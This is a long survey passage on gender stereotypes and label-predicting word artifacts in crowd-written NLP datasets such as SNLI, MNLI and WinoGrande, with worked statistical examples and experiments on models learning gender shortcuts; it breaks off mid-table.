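SNLI's premises come from Flickr30K, a set of more than 30,000 photos with five crowd-written captions each. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) shows that the captions, which in principle describe only what is visible, often go further. One photo shows a young blond woman and a bald man with crossed arms looking at each other. Two captions call the man her boss, another describes a manager talking to an employee, and only one of the five keeps to what the photo shows. Other caption writers guessed that an adult near children was a parent, or that a man and a woman were lovers.

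Van Miltenburg found these cases by browsing and doesn't estimate how common the gendered ones are. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found that Dutch and German crowd workers, like English-speaking ones, made unfounded guesses, especially by describing women with infants as mothers. For one photo, workers in all three languages suggested that the woman was a grandmother.

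In *Run Like a Girl!*, Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda (2023) studied ManyNames, a dataset in which about 36 crowd workers per photo named the person or thing marked in it. For photos of people playing sports, they compared names such as "surfer" or "tennis player" with names such as "man" or "girl". The sports names made up 46% of these responses for men and boys and 35% for women and girls. Only about 30% of the photos showed women or girls, which Harrison and colleagues attribute to what people uploaded to Flickr.

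They expect the same naming habit in caption datasets, including Flickr30K, but didn't test for it. If they are right, SNLI workers would more often have read about "a surfer" when the photo showed a man and about "a woman" when it showed a woman. Those workers would then have had less reason to mention surfing in their hypotheses about the woman.

### Details left to the writer

Writers often need details that their instructions don't supply. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) describes photos in which nobody could tell the person's gender. Many caption writers picked a gender instead of writing "person", and they seemed to pick male far more often. They often agreed with one another, which suggests that they shared assumptions.

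*REVISE* (2020) reports a similar pattern in gender labels for people who were tiny in the image or whose faces a face-detection program couldn't find. On outdoor sports fields and in parks, annotators labelled such people male 2.9 times as often as female. Some of these labels may have been correct, because a program can miss the face of someone whose build or clothes are visible. So it is hard to tell how much of the imbalance comes from guessing.

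People with a similar background may fill in missing details in the same way. Beguš (2023), in *Experimental Narratives*, asked 250 American crowd workers to continue a story in which a human creates an artificial human, who then becomes an object of love. The prompts deliberately did not specify any character's gender or profession. Every story involved science or technology, although the creator in Ovid's ancient version, the myth of Pygmalion, is an artist. The phrase "artificial human" probably encouraged this.

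Translators face the same kind of choice when only one of the two languages marks gender. In *"I'm" Lost in Translation*, Seaborn and Kim (2023) studied Tatoeba, a database of sentences translated by online contributors. They found 11,220 pairs in which the English sentence had only gender-neutral pronouns and the Japanese one had only masculine pronouns, but just 96 in which the Japanese pronouns were feminine.

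This comparison exaggerates the bias. The study's list of masculine Japanese pronouns includes words for "I" and "you" that are typical of male speech and common in conversation, but its feminine list has only one word for "I" and none for "you". A sentence in which a man uses one of these words for "I" would count as masculine even if it doesn't call anyone "he". Seaborn and Kim also couldn't tell which language each pair started in, so some translators may have removed a gender from a Japanese sentence instead of adding one.

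Instructions can also steer what writers invent. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the sample items that the makers of 14 datasets showed their workers. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's samples shared one short pattern of words, which workers could easily imitate. The paper analyzed phrasing, not gender, but a theme in the samples could spread the same way.

The sample stories for ROCStories illustrate the risk. Mostafazadeh and colleagues showed workers three stories as good models. In one, Bill and Sam play basketball; in another, a family loses its beach house to a hurricane; and in the third, a schoolgirl named Miley, the only named girl in the samples, cheats in an exam and her parents ground her. Nobody has tested whether these samples affected the workers' own stories, and three stories are too few to show intent.

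### Speed and habit

ROCStories workers earned an average of 26 cents per story and spent a median of 2.16 minutes on each. That is about $7 an hour at the median speed, and less for workers who took longer. Mostafazadeh and colleagues got the best stories when they let people write about anything they had in mind. People who write quickly and choose their own topic will presumably use whatever comes to mind first.

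Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) measured such shortcuts in *Cascading Biases*. They asked 73 crowd workers to write multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and recorded the time and keystrokes each of the 1,225 questions took, how similar each worker's questions were to one another, and how much text the worker copied from the passage. These signs of low effort correlated moderately with scores on a test of whether people stop to question an intuitive but wrong answer.

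Models that saw only part of an item, such as the answer options without the passage, did better on questions by workers who took more shortcuts. Those workers' questions were also more often invalid. Malaviya and colleagues found no simple predictor, such as a difficult passage, of when workers would take shortcuts.

Malaviya and colleagues' results support the idea that hurried writers leave repeated patterns in a dataset. Because the researchers didn't look at gender, it is still an inference that stereotypes are among those patterns. This could easily be tested by paying some workers by the hour and others by the item for the same writing task, then comparing the PMI of gendered words in the two sets.

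### A few people who write most of the items

A few people may write most of the items in a dataset of thousands. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, obtained the writers' anonymous IDs for the benchmarks CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA (science questions) and MNLI, a later inference dataset for which workers wrote hypotheses much as they did for SNLI.

| Benchmark | Items | Writers | Share by the top writer | Share by the top five |
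|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17.1% | 69.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | 52.8% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 9.6% | 22.0% |

The writers' styles were distinctive in some datasets. Geva and colleagues trained the language model BERT to predict from an item's text which of the top five writers, if any, had written it. It identified the CommonsenseQA writers well, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). The score for OpenBookQA's top writer was 0.8, but no score for MNLI reached 0.5.

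Models also relied on these styles when answering questions. Geva and colleagues trained BERT on OpenBookQA without the items of five minor writers, then tested it on those items. Across five such groups of writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than with a random split of the same size. In CommonsenseQA and MNLI, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

To check whether the unfamiliar items were harder, Geva and colleagues moved between 10% and 30% of a top writer's items into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's other items rose by 10 to 20 points in CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, so the earlier errors came from unfamiliarity with the writer's habits rather than from harder questions. In MNLI the change was marginal, possibly because the writing was divided among more people.

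None of these experiments involved gender, but the share of examples each person wrote affects how to interpret the counts of men and women. Five people wrote about 70% of CommonsenseQA. If two or three of them habitually wrote "he", they could account for much of the dataset's large male majority, which would then be poor evidence about crowd workers in general. Anyone with the writer IDs could check this by counting each person's pronouns separately.

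### The writers' own gender

Men and women may write different items, but there is little data to test this. For *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) emailed the researchers behind 23 dataset papers to ask for information about their workers. Sixteen replied, and most of them had collected none.

Biester and colleagues found four datasets that recorded the gender of the people who labelled them, covering emotions in news headlines, word similarity, the sentiment of short texts, and natural language inference. To test whether men and women labelled differently, they repeatedly split the labellers into two random groups and checked how often those groups differed as much as the men and women did.

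The only significant difference between men and women was in sentiment, where men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often and women chose the neutral and extreme options more often. Word similarity narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), even though the dataset's makers had deliberately included word pairs that men and women associate differently. Natural language inference showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.76). Neither women nor men agreed significantly more with their own gender than with the other.

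This null result concerns people labelling text rather than writing it. A labeller rates an existing text on a scale and does not choose whether the person in it is a surgeon or a nurse. Biester and colleagues say their method is hard to apply to generated text, and they warn against generalizing from four datasets, one of which had only six labellers.

### Example sentences by linguists

Kotek and colleagues counted the male and female grammatical arguments in linguists' example sentences and found that 32% were female. The share was 35.5% in articles by women and 31.7% in articles by men. This difference is statistically significant, but both groups wrote mainly about men. If the same held for crowd workers, hiring only women would close little of the gap.

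Kotek and colleagues summarize earlier studies of syntax textbooks, which disagree about whether the author's gender affects the examples. A 1997 study found that women's examples were more balanced on average, while a 2018 study found that the proportions of men and women in the examples did not differ significantly by the author's gender.

The linguists' sentences also contain gendered associations. Kotek and colleagues don't calculate PMI, but it can be calculated from their counts. In the table, a positive value means that women appear in a context more often than their overall share of 32% predicts.

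| Context | Female arguments | Male arguments | Female share | PMI with female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| family terms, such as "wife" | 410 | 310 | 57% | 0.83 |
| romance or sex | 201 | 202 | 50% | 0.64 |
| books and other intellectual activities | 330 | 673 | 33% | 0.04 |
| an occupation | 164 | 450 | 27% | −0.26 |
| violence | 97 | 462 | 17% | −0.89 |

The link between women and family resembles SNLI's association of women with "husbands". The link between gender and occupations is weaker, but it resembles SNLI's association of men with workers and engineers. Intellectual activities show almost no association with gender, unlike the traits that Huang and colleagues inferred from crowd-written stories. Negative contexts are more typical of men here. Besides the violence, sentences that express fear or anger have about three male arguments for every female one.

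Linguists know more about language than most crowd workers do and don't write for 26 cents a sentence, so their examples are good evidence that stereotyped writing doesn't require a crowd. But linguists have their own habits, such as using the names "John" and "Mary", a convention that students pick up from their textbooks. "John" accounts for 31% of the male names in their examples and "Mary" for 30% of the female ones. The female share was nearly the same in English examples (33%) and in examples from other languages (31%), and it rose by only about five percentage points in two decades.

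The comparison can't establish whether crowds or experts are worse. An example of a verb with two objects needs somebody to give something to somebody else, while an SNLI hypothesis can be about anything that fits the caption. To compare the writers fairly, researchers would have to give both groups the same captions and instructions.

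## When a pronoun predicts the answer

If "she" appeared mostly in examples with the answer "no", a model could guess the answer from the pronoun. Nobody seems to have published an audit of this in a named crowd-written benchmark, so a link between women and negative answers is still only a hypothesis. Researchers have found related patterns: workers' word choices often predict the answer, some writers contradict a sentence by changing a person's gender, and several sets of questions about photos have different typical answers for women and men.

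### Three meanings of "negative"

The claim that "she" goes with negative answers could mean that the pronoun tends to occur with labels such as "no" or "contradiction", that items portray women negatively, or that the correct answer identifies a woman as the culprit. Auditors have to specify which of these they are testing.

Three invented items about Anna separate these claims:

| Invented item | Label | Negative answer | Context unfavorable to Anna | Anna to blame |
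|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna took the 8:15 train. Did she take the 9:40? | no | yes | no | no |
| Cash disappeared, and a camera recorded Mark taking it. Did Anna take it? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Cash disappeared, and a camera recorded Anna taking it. Did Anna take it? | yes | no | yes | yes |

A program that only counted labels would treat the first two items alike, although only the second puts Anna under suspicion. It would also count the third, in which she is a thief, as evidence against a link between women and negative answers. In a dataset with many guilty women and questions like "Did she do it?", the pronoun "she" would be associated with the answer "yes".

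Labels are the easiest of the three to count. To measure contexts, researchers need human readers or a program that scores sentiment. Blame also depends on how the question is worded, so BBQ has a negative and a non-negative version of each question.

### Words that give away the label

Whether a hypothesis in SNLI is true depends on its premise, so a model that never sees the premise should do no better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of SNLI's test items right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, a later dataset made in much the same way, it got about 53% against a baseline of 35%. Poliak and colleagues reached 69% on SNLI with a neural network.

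Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers used shortcuts to write quickly. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailment, the worker wrote that there are at least three people on the dock, which drops everyone's gender and makes the number vaguer. For the neutral hypothesis, the worker added a motive by writing that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. For the contradiction, the worker wrote that she is not taking money for them.

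The same habits recur throughout the dataset. Entailments contain general words such as "outdoors" and "animal", and neutral hypotheses contain details such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite". Contradictions contain "nobody", "no" and "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo. The instructions may have encouraged some of these choices, because their example about two dogs also used "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick"). No single word explains much of the classifier's success, since even the most common of the five words most indicative of contradiction in SNLI occurs in only 3.2% of contradictions.

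The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

Workers' habit of removing gender from entailments affects any test of "she". Suppose workers write an entailment, a neutral hypothesis and a contradiction for each of 1,000 captions about women, and 200 of the entailments say "person" instead of "woman". That leaves 2,800 hypotheses with a female cue, of which 1,000, or 35.7%, are contradictions. If workers do the same for men, more than a third of the hypotheses with a male cue will also be contradictions. An auditor who checked only "she" could wrongly conclude that the pattern is specific to women.

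### The same instructions given to language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to language models and compared the results with what the crowd wrote. They used a third of the premises in SNLI's training set, which produced 133,629 training pairs per model. They checked the labels of 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's, 92.7% of the crowd's, 89.7% of Llama 2's and 83.7% of Mistral's. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

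The answer was easier to predict from the models' hypotheses than from the crowd workers'. BERT, trained on hypotheses without premises, classified 72% of the crowd's hypotheses correctly and between 86% and 96% of the models'. The models' text was repetitive. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict a premise. The clues in the models' text also overlapped with those in the crowd's. When Proebsting and Poliak trained BERT on the crowd's hypotheses and tested it on GPT-4's, it classified 88% correctly, more than it did on the crowd's.

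They also listed the most frequent words that appear with the same label at least 80% of the time. In the crowd-written text, the ten words for contradiction include "sleeping", "Nobody", "couch" and "naked", and no label's list includes a gender cue. Words like "man" and "woman" are so common in photo captions that they would surely top these lists if they met the 80% threshold. So neither word strongly predicts a label in SNLI, although the lists wouldn't show a weaker link, such as a word appearing with one label 40% of the time instead of a third.

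The word list for GPT-4's text includes the male pronoun "his" as a cue for the neutral label. It occurs 5,042 times, and 82% of the hypotheses containing it are neutral. This may be because neutral hypotheses add details that the premise doesn't mention, such as a man's friends or his reasons. "Her" isn't among the ten words listed for that label, so it is either rarer or less closely tied to it.

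#### Gendered associations

Proebsting and Poliak used PMI to find words that are associated with "woman", "man", "women" and "men" in the same hypothesis. They ignored words already in the premise and pairs that occurred fewer than three times. The table shows which of the top ten words in each list passed a likelihood-ratio test at the 0.01 level.

| Writer | "woman" | "man" | "women" | "men" |
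|---|---|---|---|---|
| crowd workers | mascara, knits, applies, makeup, knitting | none | cakes, talking | compete, suits |
| GPT-4 | bikini, oven, dress, ballroom, cookies, baking, heels | shaving, suit, mowing, beard, tie, frowning | dresses, mall, yoga, shopping, relaxing, picnic, sunbathing, dancing | suits, football, basketball, gym, skyscraper |
| Llama 2 | lap, makeup, applying, arms, nails, mirror, knitting, sunbathing, flower | shaving, basketball, beard, guitar, golf, stadium, walks | tea, clothing | football, field, basketball, games, video, playing |
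| Mistral | cradling, baby, flower, her | diving, his, swinging | Japanese, traditional | boxing, suits, sparring, fighting, basketball |

All four writers link women with looks, clothes or domestic life, and three of the four link men with sport. Nine of the crowd's 40 top words passed the test, compared with 26 of GPT-4's. GPT-4 isn't necessarily more stereotyped, because repeating the same phrases produces larger counts, which make it easier for a word to pass. Some of the words, such as "beard", aren't stereotypes.

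Proebsting and Poliak then looked at each label separately, using the gender word in the premise. Entailments and neutral hypotheses mostly followed the same stereotypes, with men as workers and soldiers. The few exceptions were links between "woman" and "scientist" in Llama 2 and Mistral, and between "woman" and "businesswoman" in GPT-4, but none of these passed the test.

#### Contradicting a sentence by changing the gender

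To create contradictions, writers sometimes changed the person's gender, so that a premise about women led to a hypothesis about men. In the crowd's text, "men" was among the top five words in contradictions of premises about "women", and it passed the test. The evidence for the opposite change was less clear, since "ladies" and "wife" were among the top words for "men" and "man" but didn't pass. GPT-4 made the change in both directions, and the links between "women" and "men" passed the test each way.

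GPT-4 also used "suits" to contradict premises about women. "Meeting" and "business" were among its top words for these contradictions, although they didn't pass. Proebsting and Poliak think such words might reflect a gender bias that treats wearing a suit as the opposite of what a woman does. But GPT-4 may have added the suits when it changed the women to men. If it replaced two women on a hike with two men in suits, the method would count "suits" as a word for contradicting "women", even though men are wearing them.

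Changing genders can tie women to contradictions even if writers do it equally often in both directions. Suppose there are 2,000 captions about men and 1,000 about women, and each gets three hypotheses. The writers keep the gender except in 5% of contradictions, where they change it. Then 100 men become women and 50 women become men:

| Hypotheses about | Total | Contradictions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
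| women | 3,050 | 1,050 | 34.4% |
| men | 5,950 | 1,950 | 32.8% |

In this example, the representation gap in the captions created a correlation between gender and answer, although nobody treated women differently from men. Proebsting and Poliak don't report how often writers changed the gender in each direction, so we don't know whether this happened in SNLI.

The comparison of models with people used only one prompt, and the models, unlike the workers, couldn't ask questions or remember their earlier hypotheses. These differences may explain some of the repetition.

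### A test for a single word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that no single word should reveal the answer to a language-understanding question. People understand a sentence by putting its words together, so in a well-made dataset each label should be equally likely whichever word one looks at. Their test measures how far a word departs from that:

$$z = \frac{p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

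Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p* is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word carries no information about the label. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so a *z* of 2 means that *p* exceeds *p*₀ by twice that amount.

Gardner and colleagues also explain how a writer's bias could produce an artifact. In their example, a writer thinks up yes/no items at random but, whenever an item contains "she" and its answer is "yes", discards it with probability *r* and thinks of another. The remaining "she" items have the answer "no" with probability 1/(2 − *r*), which is about 56% if *r* = 0.2. They don't suggest that people really write this way, only that the results look similar.

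Collecting more items from the same writers won't help, because the 56% stays the same while the deviation expected by chance shrinks. In the example with the changed genders, *z* for women and contradictions is about 1.3, which could easily be luck. With ten times as many captions and the same writing habits, *z* would be about 4.

#### A worked example

In an invented dataset with three equally common labels, *p*₀ is 1/3. "She" occurs in 900 hypotheses, of which 360 are contradictions, and "he" occurs in 1,800, of which 612 are contradictions.

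| Pronoun | Hypotheses | Contradictions | Share | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "she" | 900 | 360 | 40% | 4.2 |
| "he" | 1,800 | 612 | 34% | 0.6 |

For "she", the difference from a third is 0.067 and the chance deviation is 0.0157, which gives a *z* of 4.2. If someone had decided in advance to test only these two pronouns, a *z* above about 2.6 would be enough at the 1% level, so they could be confident that the link isn't luck.

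The *z* for "she" would be too low for somebody searching the whole vocabulary. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI and used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. That raises the threshold to about 5. They still found many more artifacts than researchers had found by ranking words by PMI, which misses common words that lean slightly toward one label. The two words with the highest *z* for the neutral label were "for" and "to".

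An odds ratio compares the two pronouns directly, which the two *z* values don't do. The odds of a contradiction are 360 to 540 for "she" and 612 to 1,188 for "he", which gives an odds ratio of 1.29 for "she" relative to "he". The 95% interval is about 1.10 to 1.53, so the data are hard to reconcile with equal odds. This comparison also deals with entailments that drop gender, as long as workers drop "he" and "she" equally often.

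These calculations treat every hypothesis as independent, but in a dataset like SNLI they aren't. Each caption has three hypotheses, and a few people may have written many of the hypotheses, so the interval could be much too narrow. Gardner and colleagues expect that hiring more writers would average out personal habits but not the ones that most people share. An auditor with the writers' IDs could recalculate the odds ratio leaving out one writer at a time and see whether it changes much.

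#### When a word may legitimately predict the answer

The expected share *p*₀ has to fit the dataset. If 60% of all answers are "yes", the baseline for every word is 60%, and an auditor who used 50% would find that most words predict "yes".

The assumption behind the test is also open to dispute. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) adopts it only for natural language inference and duplicate-question detection, where it is relatively uncontroversial. One word in SNLI's training data occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other items, for no obvious good reason.

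In questions about real people, a pronoun can predict the answer because of history rather than the writers' choices. If a benchmark asks whether various people from the 18th century held high office, "no" will be the right answer more often for women because governments excluded them. A model could still use this link between "she" and "no" to guess. History can't explain such a link when the people are invented, as in word problems and everyday stories.

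### Splitting the items by topic

The same 2,700 invented hypotheses look different when divided into domestic scenes and everything else:

| Topic | "She" hypotheses | Contradictions | "He" hypotheses | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| domestic | 600 | 270 (45%) | 480 | 216 (45%) |
| other | 300 | 90 (30%) | 1,320 | 396 (30%) |

Within each topic, "she" and "he" hypotheses are labeled contradictions equally often. Overall, "she" hypotheses get that label more often because two thirds of them are domestic, compared with 27% of "he" hypotheses, and domestic hypotheses are more often labeled contradictions.

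So these writers didn't contradict women more often than men in the same kind of scene, but they did put most of the women in domestic scenes, which is a gendered association. The pronoun still predicts the label for any model that doesn't use the topic, and predicting the label from the topic also exploits an artifact.

Whether it is fair to adjust for topic depends on how the topic was chosen. If the dataset's makers assigned it before the worker picked a gender, the comparison within topics shows that gender made no further difference. If a worker thought of a woman and therefore of a kitchen, the woman's gender affected the label through the topic, and comparing only within topics hides that effect.

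In SNLI, each caption appears once with every label, so if a topic appears more often with one label, the workers caused the imbalance. Domestic scenes may appear more often in contradictions, since "sleeping", "couch" and "television" are among the words most strongly associated with that label in the workers' sentences. The captions often describe outdoor activities, and placing people indoors is an easy way to contradict them. Nobody seems to have checked whether workers placed women at home more often than men.

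### WinoGrande's twin sentences

WinoGrande is a hard case for the claim that pronouns predict answers, because it was designed to prevent such clues. Each item is a sentence with a blank and two possible answers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) explain in *WINOGRANDE* that workers wrote the sentences in pairs, with a difference of a word or phrase that reverses the answer. In one pair, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, and the blank stands for the one who has less time to get ready for school, which is Robert. In the other sentence, "less" becomes "more" and the answer becomes Samuel.

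The instructions for items about people were to use two people of the same gender. If both options are always the same gender, a woman can't be the wrong option more often than a man. Twin sentences also prevent gender from predicting whether the first or the second name is the answer, because both sentences have the same names and each name is correct once.

The twins don't prevent every disparity. A dataset made entirely of twins could still have twice as many men as women, put all the women in beauty salons, or describe one gender more unkindly. In another pair, William climbs beginner walls and Jason climbs advanced ones, and the reader must decide who is weak in one sentence and who is strong in the other. The answers would still balance perfectly if the pairs about women mostly concerned weakness or laziness and those about men mostly concerned hobbies.

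#### What filtering removed

The workers wrote 77,000 sentences, and about 53,000 of them passed a check by three other workers. Sakaguchi and colleagues then used a program called AFLITE to remove items with hidden clues. They first trained the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 items, which they later discarded, and used the model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers. AFLITE trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and tested them on the rest. In each round, it removed up to 500 items that at least 75% of the classifiers had answered correctly, and it stopped when it found fewer than 500 such items.

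One pattern it caught, unrelated to gender, involved positive and negative wording. In the climbing pair, the answer to the "weak" sentence is the person described unfavorably in the first half, so a model could match negative with negative without understanding the sentence.

AFLITE filtered each sentence separately, so it sometimes removed one twin and kept the other. About a third of the 12,282 items in the filtered set, or roughly 4,000, have no twin. Sakaguchi and colleagues also released a larger training set made up entirely of twins, but the development and test parts come from the filtered set.

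For items without a twin, nothing guarantees that gender and answer are unrelated. *WINOWHAT* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the labels of the 1,267 development items are balanced overall, but this doesn't rule out a link. Suppose the first name is correct in 60 of 100 unpaired items about women and 40 of 100 about men. The first name would then be correct in exactly half of the 200 items, yet gender would still predict the answer. There is no particular reason to think that AFLITE caused such an imbalance, but checking would require a count. Any link would be only between gender and the position of the correct name, since both names in an item have the same gender.

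A stricter method is to change the pronoun. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* describes Winogender, a bias test of 240 sentences, each with male, female and neutral versions that have the same answer. The pronoun therefore can't predict the answer, but the sentences come from templates rather than crowd workers.

### Published counts for negative answers and contexts

The closest published audit of a gender-answer correlation, *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022), studied five datasets of questions about photos, four of them written by crowd workers. In the crowd-written sets, about twice as many questions contained only male words as contained only female words. This imbalance may come from the photos, which were largely taken from COCO, a collection with more than twice as many images of men as of women.

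The answers differed as well. In VQA 2.0, one of the crowd-written sets, "skateboarding" is the answer to 835 questions about men and 60 about women. Because there are more questions about men, Hirota and colleagues adjust for the totals:

$$\text{bias score} = \frac{c_m}{c_m + r\,c_w}$$

Here *c*ₘ and *c*w are the numbers of times an answer occurs with men and women, and *r* is the number of questions about men divided by the number about women. A score of 0.5 means no link to gender, and a score near 1 means the answer is linked to men. With 64,990 questions about men and 31,690 about women, "skateboarding" scores about 0.87. "Blonde" is about four times as common among the answers for women as among those for men, so it scores about 0.2.

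These correlations between gender and answer are real, but they don't involve the answer "no". Hirota and colleagues left out "yes", "no" and numbers when they compared the most common answers, so they don't report whether "no" is more frequent for women. The workers may also have described the photos correctly. If most of the skateboarders in the photos are men, the correlation comes from the choice of photos. Topics also differ by gender. In OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, science and vehicles lean toward men, and cooking and weather toward women. An audit of "yes" and "no" would therefore need to split the questions by topic.

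Hirota and colleagues also read more than 300 samples from each dataset to look for sexist content. In one photo a girl stands in front of a mirror with a camera, and "flirt" is one of the accepted answers to what she is doing. Workers who were asked what two women were talking about suggested men, hair and shopping, although no photo could show that. Such items appeared in three of the four crowd-written sets, but not in Visual7W, whose makers had filtered out questions that the photo couldn't answer. These examples show that unfavorable contexts exist, but showing that women appear in them more often would require a count for each gender.

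One count does link a gender cue to a negative label. Poliak and colleagues report that 55% of the 80 hypotheses containing "woman" in the MPE dataset are contradictions. The most common label covers about 42% of MPE's test items, and against that baseline *z* is a little over 2. This would be suggestive if the word had been chosen in advance, but it means little for a word picked from a whole vocabulary. MPE's hypotheses are also simplified photo captions, so nobody wrote them with a label in mind. A model given only the hypotheses did no better on MPE than always choosing the most common label.

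Large collections of found text, which provide a comparison for negative contexts, don't show women more negatively than men overall. *The Pile* (2021), a collection used to train language models, reports no significant difference in sentiment between the words that occur with "he" and those that occur with "she". The individual words differ, but not always to women's disadvantage. "Criminal" and "offensive" are associated more with men, and "happy" and "sexual" more with women. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) finds neutral or weakly positive sentiment in sentences with most demographic terms, including gendered ones, across several collections. Averages can hide negative contexts, such as a murdered wife, when positive ones, such as a happy bride, offset them. Text that people write on request may also differ from text they write for other reasons.

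Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022) also report a null result for gender and negation, though in models rather than in a dataset's labels. For *Not another Negation Benchmark*, they built NaN-NLI, a test of 258 sentence pairs involving words like "not" and "never". They swapped the genders, changing "he" to "she" and "Ed" to "Sally", and noticed no difference in general between the original and altered items. Their models were trained on MNLI, so a strong link there between "she" and contradiction might have shown up. But they give no figures, and they built the test themselves from examples in a grammar book, so the result doesn't show how crowd workers use pronouns.

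## What models learn from skewed training data

A model can learn to use gender as a clue if its training data link gender strongly enough to the answer. A 2026 experiment showed this clearly by planting such a link in biographies. The evidence about crowd-written benchmarks is weaker. Models trained on SNLI and MNLI respond differently to "male" and "female", but they had already learned from huge amounts of other text, and the experiments don't cleanly separate the effect of that text from the effect of the benchmarks.

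### From a correlation to a wrong answer

The worry about skewed training data depends on four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. A gender cue correlates with the label in the training data. Counting can establish this.
2. The model can detect the cue. This is rarely in doubt for a word like "she", but a subtler cue, such as an unfamiliar name, needs a test of whether changing it affects the output.
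3. Using the cue lowers the training loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the labels, which training tries to reduce. The cue has to improve the predictions of a model that already uses the rest of the item.
4. The model therefore relies on the cue and makes mistakes where the correlation is absent. To show this, researchers have to train the same model on skewed and on balanced data, then test both versions on items without the correlation.

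The third claim can easily be false even when the first is true. In the invented hypotheses split by topic, for example, a model would gain nothing from the pronoun if it used the topic or could work out every answer from the text.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive how much a cue should affect a model that has learned its training data perfectly. Their formula is for two labels, 1 and 0. It assumes that the gender cue *s* and the rest of the text *x* are unrelated among items with the same label:

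$$\log\frac{p(1 \mid x, s)}{p(0 \mid x, s)} = \log\frac{p(1 \mid x)}{p(0 \mid x)} + \log\frac{p(s \mid 1)}{p(s \mid 0)}$$

The left side is the model's log-odds for label 1. The first term on the right is what the log-odds would be without the cue, and the last term depends only on how common the cue is with each label.

In the invented dataset, the odds of a contradiction were 1.29 times as high for "she" as for "he". If a model learned this correlation and gave a hypothesis with "he" a 50% chance of being a contradiction, changing the pronoun to "she" would raise that to 56%. If the chance was already 99%, the change would raise it only to 99.2%. So a weak correlation should mostly affect items that are hard for the model.

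### A planted correlation

Matton and colleagues also tested the whole argument on six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had to decide whether a short biography described an attorney or a paralegal. The researchers removed giveaway words such as "lawyer" and fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 2,000 biographies. In one version of the training data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. In the other, each job was half men and half women.

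The researchers tested the models on the same 582 biographies with three arrangements of gender, changing names and pronouns where necessary. Each score in the table is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen paralegal as more likely to be a paralegal than a randomly chosen attorney, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Training data | Test with the same link | Test with no link | Test with the link reversed |
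|---|---|---|---|
| 95% link between gender and job | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| no link | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

The models trained on skewed data scored slightly better when the test had the same skew. On the reversed test, where most of the attorneys were women, the models did much worse than guessing. Pretraining, the earlier training on general text, can't explain this drop, because the same models scored 0.762 on the reversed test before fine-tuning.

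Pretraining may have contributed a little, though. On the reversed test, averaging each untuned model's answers over a male and a female version of the biography raised the score from 0.762 to 0.792, which suggests that the models already relied slightly on gender.

The experiment shows that the argument can hold, but not that it holds for crowd-written benchmarks. Its 95% link between gender and occupation is far stronger than the links researchers have reported between pronouns and labels in such datasets. Under the formula, changing "he" to "she" would multiply the odds of "paralegal" by 361, whereas in the invented example it would multiply the odds of a contradiction by 1.29. Removing words that revealed the occupation also made the biographies harder to classify, which made gender more useful as a clue.

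### Models trained on SNLI and MNLI

Most experiments with crowd-written benchmarks used older models. Sharma and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and BART, which date from 2018 and 2019, after fine-tuning each on SNLI and on MNLI. The researchers used short premises about 38 occupations and removed any that contained names or gendered words. They paired each premise, such as "A nurse is sitting on a bench in the park", with two hypotheses: "This text talks about a female occupation" and the same sentence with "male" instead of "female".

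The researchers used three measures:

- *S* is the percentage of pairs for which the model gave both hypotheses the same label. A low value indicates bias.
- ΔP is the average difference between the two entailment probabilities, in percentage points. A high value indicates bias.
- *B* is the percentage of pairs for which the hypothesis that matched the stereotype got the higher entailment probability. A model that ignored the stereotypes would score about 50%.

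The table gives results for premises from the dataset each model was trained on. The last column shows ΔP after the researchers added gender-swapped copies of sentences about occupations to the training data.

| Model | Trained on | *S* | *B* | ΔP | ΔP with swapped data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI | 51.0% | 70.1% | 43.0 | 35.0 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | 72.1% | 77.8% | 27.2 | 34.0 |
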